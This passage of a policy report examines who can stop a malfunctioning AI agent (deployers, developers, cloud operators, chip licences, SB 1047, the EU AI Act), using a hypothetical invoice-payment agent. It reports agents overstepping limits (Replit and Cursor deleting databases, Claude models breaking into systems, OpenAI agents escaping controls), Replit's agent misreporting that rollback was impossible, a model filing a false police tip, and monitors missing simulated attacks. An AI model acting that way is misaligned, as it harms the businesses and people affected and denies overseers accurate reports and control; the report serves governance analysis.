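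When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had relied on the agent's answer, he might have abandoned recoverable data. Anyone who has just stopped an agent should check its account of the damage against logs, documentation and the records of outside services such as the bank.

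Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and created a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change live code. The separation is probably the most valuable change because it prevents the agent from doing this particular damage even if nobody reacts in time.

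Rollback also discards good work. If Firm D restores Monday's accounts on Wednesday, the genuine invoices it paid on Tuesday will look unpaid again, and the restarted agent may pay them twice. Firm D would have to re-enter Tuesday's payments from its bank statement before letting the agent resume.

Firm D also can't roll back anything outside its own systems. Restoring the accounting database doesn't return a bank transfer. Firm D must ask its bank to recall the money from the fraudster's bank, and the fraudster may already have moved it, since an instant transfer in euros normally arrives within ten seconds. Nor can Firm D take back emails that people have read or trade secrets that an agent has published. It can at most partly offset such actions, for example by sending a correction or claiming on its insurance.

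This limits what a restore function can achieve. MuleSoft promises that one command returns a halted agent to its exact state before the freeze, "without manual data repair". For the invoice agent, that state includes a supplier list containing the fraudster's account number. Restoring the agent without correcting the list would restart the false payments.

Firm D therefore needs a control that applies before the agent takes an irreversible action. It could hold every payment to a newly changed account for a day, or require a clerk to approve it. The existing rule that a person must approve payments above €10,000 doesn't help, because the false invoices are smaller. A one-day hold would delay payments to some honest suppliers, but it would give Firm D time to stop a mistaken one.

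### How ready deployers are

The best public evidence covers the products that deployers buy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using public information up to 31 December 2025 and correspondence with the companies. It found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, could run autonomously but had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, the customer's only options were to stop all its agents or withdraw the deployment.

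Monitoring tools were also inconsistent. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions. Twelve provided no usage monitoring, or notified users only when they reached a usage limit. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had started. Six agents from business platforms could start work in response to an event such as a new email and carry it out with no person involved, so they may be running when nobody is at a screen to stop them.

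Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the controls, so a documented stop button may fail when it is needed. A company may also have a stop button that it hasn't documented. They gave the 30 developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments. The index leaves out agents made for a single field, so it would not have covered Firm B's invoice agent. Some of the products it does cover have probably changed since 2025. The index still shows that a business could buy a well-known autonomous agent without finding any published instructions for stopping it.

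Even less is known about deployers. A McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, which Staufer and colleagues cite, found that 62 per cent were at least experimenting with agents. It doesn't show how many of those companies keep a list of their agents' credentials, have someone on call at weekends or have ever rehearsed a stop. In the absence of such data, companies that sell stop controls make their own claims. MuleSoft, for instance, asserts that on most platforms an operator can only tear down the runtime, the software on which all the agents run, and that this takes several minutes. It offers no survey or test to support "most", though the index confirms that some platforms have only a switch that stops all agents at once.

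Even a precise control can be too slow if a person has to operate it. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). Nobody could have read the command, understood it and stopped the agent in that time. The company's realistic protections would have been to deny the agent permission to delete the database and to keep a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

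### Noticing that something is wrong

Anthropic's October report includes a case in which Anthropic was both the model's developer and the agent's operator, and needed no customer's permission to stop either. Nobody there noticed what the agent was doing, so nobody stopped it.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it generated example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public, and the model filled in the form for a real homicide. It wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule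 out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model submitted the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip until then. They searched the website's records and found it marked as spam, so it had never reached investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police nevertheless criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip and called the delay unacceptable.

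Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact". That is fair for a tip that no detective read, but detectives did not see it because the website marked it as spam, and Anthropic had no part in that. Pressing a stop button a minute after the form was submitted would not have recalled it. If Anthropic had detected the submission promptly, it could have warned the police within a day and checked whether the same test was submitting forms elsewhere. The report also describes another incident, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

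After investigating, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, one of the widest controls available to an operator (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Access is to remain off until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Slower and more serious incidents had also gone unnoticed. In four cases, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, ample time for a person to stop them. Anthropic identified three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models had done. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which dated from January 2026 and was found only in August. Anthropic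 then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. No team of people could read that much, so an operator on this scale depends on software to detect problems.

OpenAI now sets a deadline for acting on such warnings. It overhauled its response system after its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. When an AI monitor alerts staff to apparently dangerous activity, they must pause it unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Requiring a pause in doubtful cases is a sensible way to deal with operators' hesitation. Thirty minutes is fast enough for an intrusion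 that unfolds over a day, but far too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

Monitors miss some problems. Axios also reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight attacks every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so an ordinary malfunction may be easier to spot.

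A furniture maker such as Firm D can't match either company's monitoring, but it has some advantages. It runs a few agents in a narrow line of work, and somebody already checks the bank statements where false payments show up. A rule in the accounting software could alert a clerk whenever the account number on an invoice differs from the supplier's last one, and hold the payment until the clerk has telephoned the supplier. Without such a rule, Firm D may first learn of the fraud a month later, when the real supplier calls about the unpaid invoice.

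## Fine-tuned models and downloaded weights

Firm D controls its own program and bank key wherever the model runs, but Developer A's power over an agent depends on who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces.

### What fine-tuning changes

To have a model fine-tuned for its agent, Firm B might collect 5,000 old invoices, each paired with an experienced clerk's decision. Training software runs the model on an invoice, measures how far the output is from the clerk's decision, adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap and moves on to the next invoice. The resulting derivative should handle furniture invoices better than the original, though it may still pay a fraudster whose invoice looks genuine.

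Some fine-tuning methods change all the weights and produce a complete new model. Methods that need less computation leave the original model unchanged and train only an adapter, which is useless without the original. If Developer A hosts Firm B's adapter, Developer A can unload it and stop every agent that uses it without disturbing other customers. If Developer A withdraws the original model, every adapter that depends on its hosted copy stops working, including those with nothing wrong with them. Neither step stops a complete copy on someone else's computers.

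Fine-tuning a model can also make whoever does it legally responsible for the result. SB 1047 set the threshold at a fixed amount of computing power, while the EU's guidelines generally set it at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on Firm B's 5,000 invoices would use far less than either amount. A company that is responsible for a derivative may still be unable to shut it down, because its ability to do so depends on where the derivative runs.

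### Who can stop the model in each place

If the fine-tuned model stays on Developer A's servers, Firm B usually gets only a new model name to put in its requests, and Developer A can disable that name as easily as any other.

Firm B picks Developer A's model from Cloud C's marketplace, fine-tunes it there and sends its requests to Cloud C. Cloud C can disable the fine-tuned model directly, but Developer A has to ask Cloud C to do it, as Anthropic asked AWS in June 2026. If several operators sell the model, Developer A has to ask each of them. Removing a model from the marketplace only keeps new customers from choosing it, so the operator must also cut off the copies that existing customers are running.

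Banks, intelligence agencies and armed forces may run a model inside a closed network, which outsiders can't reach over the internet. The developer hands over the weights and the customer or its contractor installs them, after which the developer has no connection it could cut to shut the model down.

Finally, Firm D may run downloaded weights on a machine in the office, perhaps without Developer A's knowledge.

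| Where the model runs | Developer | Cloud operator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | One agent: yes, if it can identify the requests. All copies: yes | One agent: only if the agent's program runs on its machines. All copies: no | One agent: yes. All copies: no |
| Cloud marketplace | One agent: with the operator's help. All copies: with the help of every operator that hosts the model | One agent: yes. All copies: only those it hosts | One agent: yes. All copies: no |
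| Closed network | One agent: no. All copies: no | One agent: yes, if it runs the network's computers. All copies: only those on its computers | One agent: yes. All copies: only those in its network |
| Downloaded weights, rented server | One agent: no. All copies: no | One agent: yes, if it can find the server. All copies: only those on its machines | One agent: yes. All copies: only its own |
| Downloaded weights, private machine | One agent: no. All copies: no | One agent: no. All copies: no | One agent: yes. All copies: only its own |

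The deployer can stop its own agent in every arrangement. A single company can stop all copies only when the developer has kept the weights to itself and nobody has stolen them. SB 1047 allowed for this by limiting its shutdown duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

### Claude inside the Pentagon's systems

The closed-network case came before two courts in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon). The department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. In early March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries,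 warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during military operations.

Anthropic said in a filing to the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April.

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. Anthropic's role ends when it provides the model to the defence department or a defence contractor, and it can't see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The ban on autonomous warfare was "a purely contractual limit" that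 Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

Anthropic can't gain access through updates either. To update a Claude model, it has to train a replacement, because it can't patch the model like ordinary software. The cloud providers and the department test the replacement before the department approves it for use.

Much of this evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in appearing powerless. But the department could have pointed to a back door in its own systems if it had found one. It offered no rebuttal and had backed away from the claim by the time Lin ruled in August, so this is unusually good evidence about a closed network. If the June order against Fable 5 had covered a model in such a network, Anthropic could only have asked the customer to switch it off.

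Government customers had already shown that they could stop using Claude themselves. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the District Court, the General Services Administration announced that its AI platform for agencies would suspend all Anthropic models immediately, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks. But the Department of War gave its own units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. An organisation that can shut off a model itself may still need months to replace it if other systems depend on it.

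The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, considered a broader kind of control. In the spring it had asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the exclusion under the broader of the two statutes. They relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks that government users requested. The government's briefs in California had cited one such incident from 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

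According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority responded to the lack of a kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't rely forever on old models "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

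The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic can't halt a model it has delivered, but it decides before delivery what the model will refuse to do. Those refusals are built into the weights, so they work even where a remote command couldn't reach the model. They are a poor substitute for a shutdown switch because Anthropic can't use them to respond to a fault that appears six months later.

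The ruling makes it harder to give developers a shutdown duty. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. On that reading, keeping a remote switch to comply with a safety law might make a developer a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" to require intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one. Whatever it decides, a military customer is unlikely to accept a switch that a supplier controls. In a closed network, the duty to be able to stop an agent makes sense only for the customer or the contractor that runs the system.

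### Why withdrawal doesn't reach existing copies

With a closed network, the developer at least knows who has the model. With published weights, it often doesn't.

A downloaded model is a set of files that a program can load and run without contacting Developer A. Developer A could bundle the weights with software that checks online for permission before each run, but anyone who has the files can delete that check or load the weights with a different program. If Developer A removes the files from its website, it prevents new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies.

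In August 2024, for example, the AI company Runway deleted its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, including a widely used copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Programs that tried to download the model from that page failed, but other users uploaded the same files elsewhere, and people with saved copies could keep using them.

A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a published model can release a corrected version, which helps if deployers install it. Only stopping updates would leave the faulty version in use. The developer can also ask Hugging Face and the cloud operators to remove the copies they host. That may stop many businesses from using the model, since they often rent access to open models to avoid running the hardware themselves.

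Licence terms give developers only limited power to shut down a downloaded model. If a user breaks the terms of Meta's Llama licences, Meta can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. To enforce this, Meta would have to find the user and perhaps go to court, which could take months. Many other open models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't let a developer withdraw copyright permission from a user who has kept to the terms, even if the model has a serious fault.

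For an ordinary company, a warning is probably the most useful measure. If Firm D learned that its model follows instructions hidden in invoices, it could stop the agent within minutes. Developer A would need a way to reach Firm D, such as an email address collected at download. Developer A would still miss deployers that got the weights from another site, or that run a derivative under a different name without knowing which model it came from. A criminal who uses the model to forge invoices would ignore the warning.

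### The dispute over open weights

A law requiring every developer to be able to stop all copies of its model would in effect ban open release. A developer could comply if it kept the weights on its own servers, but not if it published them. Defenders of open weights raise this objection to broad shutdown duties. Legislators can avoid the problem by limiting the duty to copies that the developer controls, but the duty then would not cover copies that others run from published weights.

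Open release also has benefits that a ban would remove. Firm D could keep its invoices on its own machine, and it could not lose its model overnight because of a supplier or foreign government, as Fable 5's customers did. Outside researchers can study the weights directly. A national ban would bind only developers within that country's reach, so people elsewhere could go on publishing weights.

Critics reply that open release is dangerous because published weights cannot be recalled. Developers often discover flaws after release. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline and bring it back with a better classifier. If it had published the weights, neither step would have stopped anyone who already had a copy. Anyone who downloads the weights can also run them without the classifiers and fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, sometimes with very few examples.

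This argument is strong for severe misuse, such as cyberattacks, because the person running the model doesn't want it to stop. It is much weaker for accidents like the false payments, because Firm D wants to stop them and can do so whether or not Developer A can recall the model.

The danger of a new release also depends on what people can already download. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest closed models by some months. They are capable enough for agents that do real work. Kilo customers who switched to MiniMax M3 after the June shutdown, for example, were using it to write code. Publishing a model weaker than these adds little risk, since a criminal could already use the better ones. The first open model with a new dangerous capability adds far more, because nobody can take that capability back afterwards. The short gap also means that when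 closed developers ban an attacker, they give defenders time to repair their systems, but within a year the attacker may be able to run an equally capable model on their own hardware.

Large open models are somewhat harder to run beyond anyone else's control because of the hardware they need. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Many people who want to run a model of that size have to rent machines, and the owner of those machines can stop the copy if it knows the copy is there. Smaller open models run on a good laptop, where no outside company can stop them.

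A duty to recall published weights would therefore come too late to help. If legislators believe that a model is too dangerous to publish without a way to recall it, they should regulate the decision to publish. They could, for example, require the developer to test what the model can do after someone has fine-tuned away its refusals. For less dangerous models, it would be cheaper to require that deployers be able to stop their own agents and that publishers warn deployers of serious faults. Neither requirement would stop a determined criminal, but together they would deal with most accidents like Firm D's.

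## Cloud operators as holders of a switch

A company that rents out computers can stop whatever runs on them, even without the customer's consent. When an agent uses downloaded weights on a rented server, the cloud operator is the only company besides the deployer that can halt it. The operator's main weakness is that it rarely knows when an agent needs stopping.

### What a cloud operator can stop

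Firm D rents a virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one, from Cloud C. Cloud C controls the software that divides up the physical computer, so it can pause Firm D's machine or power it off. Pausing stops the invoice agent mid-step and preserves its working memory, which may later show which payments were under way. But when Cloud C resumes the machine, the agent carries on with the fraudster's account number still in memory. Powering off loses anything the program hasn't saved.

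Cloud C can also leave the machine running and block its network connections. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that the operator keeps control of the network even when a customer rents a whole physical computer and installs all the software themselves. If Firm D tells Cloud C which address belongs to the bank, Cloud C can block only that address.

Suspending Firm D's account is much broader. It halts every machine Firm D rents from Cloud C, including any that run a forgotten sub-agent, and stops a schedule from restarting the agent there. It may also take down Firm D's web shop and lock its staff out of the records they need to trace the false payments. If Cloud C also hosts the model, it can disable that copy, as AWS did at Anthropic's request in June 2026.

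These powers matter most when nobody else can or will act. Suppose an intruder has changed Firm D's passwords, Firm B has gone out of business and the agent runs on downloaded weights. Firm D can still call Cloud C, prove its identity from the billing records and have the machine switched off.

If the deployer is a criminal, someone else has to request the shutdown. A company under attack can usually find the attacking machine's internet address in its logs, then look up in public registers which operator holds that address. The victim can therefore complain to Cloud C without knowing who built the agent or which model it uses. Heim and colleagues give the example that an operator might disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

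### Why a faulty agent looks like ordinary computing

Cloud operators know more about their customers than about what the customers' programs are doing. According to Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six operators and read the privacy policies of several, operators hold customers' names, payment details and the addresses they log in from. They record which machines each customer uses and for how long, and they often measure electricity use and network traffic. They don't normally look at customers' code or data. Heim and colleagues therefore consider it highly feasible to cut off an account, but currently impossible to cut off a particular model, or one that is behaving dangerously, without access to that code or data.

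For the invoice agent, Cloud C would see a small server that is busy for a few seconds at a time and exchanges encrypted messages with Developer A, an email service and a bank. A payment to the fraudster produces almost the same traffic as a payment to a timber merchant.

Software can sort computing jobs by type. Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that distinguished ten kinds of model with 95 per cent accuracy after being trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. They warn that researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, under unusually uniform conditions. They also warn that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if an alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

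Higher accuracy wouldn't solve the problem for agents, because an agent that pays a fraudster does the same type of computing as one that pays a real supplier. Even a classifier that could recognise faults would raise too many false alarms. If Cloud C hosted 10,000 agents and one was faulty, a classifier with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 500 healthy ones.

Cloud operators might be able to detect some misuse from the amount of computing it uses. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes an attacker who runs a model for very long periods to find vulnerabilities in code, but expresses doubt that this much computing is, or will remain, unusual enough for an operator to notice.

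### SB 1047's rule for computing clusters

California came close to giving cloud operators a shutdown duty in 2024. The enrolled text of SB 1047, the version that both houses passed and the governor vetoed, put duties on operators of computing clusters as well as on model developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a computing cluster by three conditions:

- Data-centre links of over 100 gigabits per second connect the machines, directly or through one another.
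- Together they have a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations (single calculations) per second.
- They can be used for training AI.

The speed and capacity figures match those in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required owners of such clusters to report them to the government.

The duties applied to a cluster's owner only when a customer used computing resources "that would be sufficient to train a covered model". Until 2027 a covered model meant one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the numbers of operations, but the dollar amounts could have changed only with inflation.

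The operator needed written procedures for dealing with such a customer. It had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Each time the customer returned for computing on that scale, the operator had to validate the information and repeat the assessment. It also had to log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the machines and keep records of its compliance for seven years.

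Finally, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". The words "or operate" were a late addition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises the June 2024 draft, under which the operator had to be able to shut down only resources used to train a covered model. The enrolled text would have covered a company that rented tens of thousands of AI chips purely to run agents, because the test was what the chips could do, regardless of how the customer used them.

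The rule required the operator to have a switch but set no conditions for using it. The bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but it did not require this of cluster operators, though they would know even less about who depended on the machines. The civil penalty was at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. For an operator renting out $100 million worth of computing, $50,000 is trivial, so the state's power to seek a court order would probably have mattered more.

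### Would the invoice agent reach the threshold?

Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip at the time, to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. They assume the chips run at 34 per cent of their theoretical maximum speed.

In the standard example, Firm D's program sends requests to a model on Developer A's servers, so Firm D rents no AI chips. On the generous assumption that Firm D's ordinary server performs a trillion (10^12) operations per second, it would need 10^14 seconds, or about three million years, to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster that only just met SB 1047's definition could reach that total in under twelve days at full capacity.

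| What the customer rents | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| One ordinary server, running the program of an API-based agent | About 3 million years |
| One machine with eight H100s, running a downloaded model | About 1,850 years |
| 60,000 H100s | 90 days |

Firm D would still fall below the threshold if the model's own computation were counted. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. If the model has 100 billion parameters and each invoice takes 20,000 tokens, one invoice requires 4 × 10^15 operations. Firm D would have to process 25 billion invoices to reach the threshold. It would also be billions of invoices short of the lower threshold for fine-tuning.

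The bill set no period within which the customer's resources had to be sufficient, so read literally, it would cover any computer given enough time. A court would probably reject that reading. Even under it, Firm D's server only runs a program that sends requests to someone else's model, so it doesn't "operate" a model under Firm D's control.

The rule could have applied to the invoice agent only through Developer A. If Developer A rented a large enough cluster, the rule would have required the cluster's operator to be able to shut down the machines running the model. Shutting them down would have stopped the false payments, but also the work of every other customer those machines served.

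### The federal identity-check proposal and its successors

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have covered much smaller customers, but only foreign ones. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American cloud operators and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Operators would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The government could have ordered operators to restrict an account or a whole jurisdiction, but according to Heim and colleagues, only in response to a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity by foreign customers.

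The identity checks had no computing threshold, so they would have covered Firm D if it were a European company renting one server from an American operator. Cloud C would then have known whom to call about the agent, but not that a supplier's account number was wrong. An honest mistake by Firm D's agent would not have justified a restriction.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition of a cloud service was too broad and could cover almost any online service into which users enter information. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that foreign customers would lose trust in American operators, and complained that the government had published little evidence that the checks would work.

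The proposal seems to have lapsed, with neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reporting of large training runs. This didn't formally end the identity checks, which also rested on an order he had issued in January 2021.

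Its successors deal with Chinese access to American chips. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud operators voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, as *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports.

The department went further on 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

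Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip capacity. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, counted across linked data centres. That is far below SB 1047's threshold but far more than an invoice agent needs. The rule may force a data centre to drop a customer because of who owns that customer. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists would require a data centre to be able to halt a malfunctioning agent.

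### The case for using cloud operators as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for giving cloud operators a role in AI regulation. Training a frontier model, or running one for millions of users, takes tens of thousands of chips, which few companies own. A regulator could therefore oversee many AI developers by working with a few operators. Governments already use private companies this way when they require banks to check customers' identities and airlines to turn away certain passengers.

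The paper proposes that cloud operators secure the models on their machines against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report to the government, and enforce the rules by limiting or cutting off computing power. An operator might refuse to start a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the authorities, or halt a deployed model that was causing harm. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the US government would need new legal powers for much of this, and they want customers to have a way to appeal.

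*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stricter rules. Operators would have to deny computing power above a threshold to anyone whose identity they hadn't verified, and regulators would inspect the operators' logs.

Both proposals are plausible for a frontier training run, which is large, lasts for months and has an identifiable customer. Neither would catch the invoice agent. Heim and colleagues themselves say that their approach works best for large-scale training and deployment.

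Identity checks on cloud customers are hard to extend from training AI models to running them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) observes that existing computing thresholds apply to training, while AI systems' capabilities increasingly come from how people run them, including as agents. Identity checks suit a customer who rents a cluster for weeks, but they fit poorly with huge numbers of small requests that programs generate automatically. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service, but this holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user isn't especially capable.

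A threshold low enough to include the invoice agent would also include nearly every business that rents a server, and the operator would have to investigate millions of customers to learn about a handful of faults. It makes more sense to require operators to respond quickly to a credible complaint, whatever the size of the customer. Operators could then use their power to switch off a machine without having to find the fault themselves.

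Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will let operators verify more. A protected area of the chip would let a customer prove certain facts about its software without revealing the rest. Firm D might prove that it was running an approved version of Firm B's program, but the approved version would also pay the fraudster.

### Chips that need an operating licence

A more radical idea is to build the switch into the chip. Heim and colleagues cite two 2024 discussions of such controls, one by Aarne and colleagues and one by Kulp and colleagues. In one design, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, which is a digitally signed file that permits a set amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance, and slows or stops when the allowance runs out. The owner must then get another licence from the regulator or manufacturer.

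Such a licence could reach machines that no cloud operator controls, such as those in a private data centre running downloaded weights. It might also deter chip smuggling, since smuggled chips would eventually become useless. But it would work only on chips built or updated to enforce it, and owners of the many chips already in use could refuse the update.

Chip licences that must be renewed would be nearly useless as an emergency stop for a small agent. The invoice agent's program runs on an ordinary processor that needs no such licence. Its model runs on Developer A's chips, and letting their licences expire would cut off everyone else whose requests they handle. If Firm D ran a downloaded model on its own licensed chip, the regulator could refuse to renew the licence, but the agent could keep paying the fraudster for a month if the regulator had just issued a 30-day licence. A shorter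 licence would allow a faster stop but would make every chip owner depend on a renewal service that might fail.

### Privacy, market power and moving abroad

Privacy is the most serious objection to making operators watch for trouble. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme would cover a few large companies and rely mostly on technical records, such as the number of chips in use. SB 1047 similarly let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of information about individuals. This reply is reasonable for training runs, but it fails for small agents. To detect the false payments, Cloud C would have to read Firm D's invoices, including suppliers' names and bank details, and do the same for its other tenants. A duty to act when Firm D calls raises little privacy concern because Firm D chooses what to disclose.

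One objection is that a shutdown duty could increase the market power of large cloud operators, which can afford lawyers and identity checks more easily than small ones. Some large operators also sell their own models or own stakes in developers, as Amazon does in Anthropic, so they might cut off a competitor more readily than a partner. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their proposed rules would apply only to customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. To limit conflicts of interest, they suggest government inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for operators. A shutdown duty that covered small customers would also need a quick appeal process, because those customers can't negotiate with a large operator on equal terms.

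Strict rules in one country might also drive customers to operators elsewhere. Heim and colleagues want governments to agree on common standards. They raise the possibility of withholding advanced chips from countries that refuse, but warn that this carries significant risks, including harm to the American chip industry, and needs further study. They also argue that a developer would find it hard to evade a well-chosen threshold by splitting a training run, because the next generation of models would need about ten times as much computing and the developer would have to spread it over more than ten operators.

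That argument depends on the size of the computing job. Anyone can copy the invoice agent's program to a server in another country within minutes, and a chip shortage would not prevent it. Firm D would not try to evade a shutdown, but its backup system might start the agent at a second operator when the machine at Cloud C goes down. Cloud C should therefore tell Firm D before it shuts the machine down, or immediately afterwards, so that somebody can disable the backup. A criminal will move the agent deliberately, but needs a new account and a working means of payment each time, and the delay gives victims a chance to change their passwords.

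## How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI the way EU product safety law regulates lifts and toys. The seller must make the product safe before it goes on sale, and authorities can order it off the market if it turns out to be dangerous. Under the Act, the builder of a high-risk agent must provide a way to stop it, and the deployer must suspend it when it endangers people or their rights. The model developer has separate duties, none of which mentions a shutdown switch. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, so the first of them start in December 2027.

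### Providers and deployers

A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. This definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, applies whether or not anyone pays. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity, according to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

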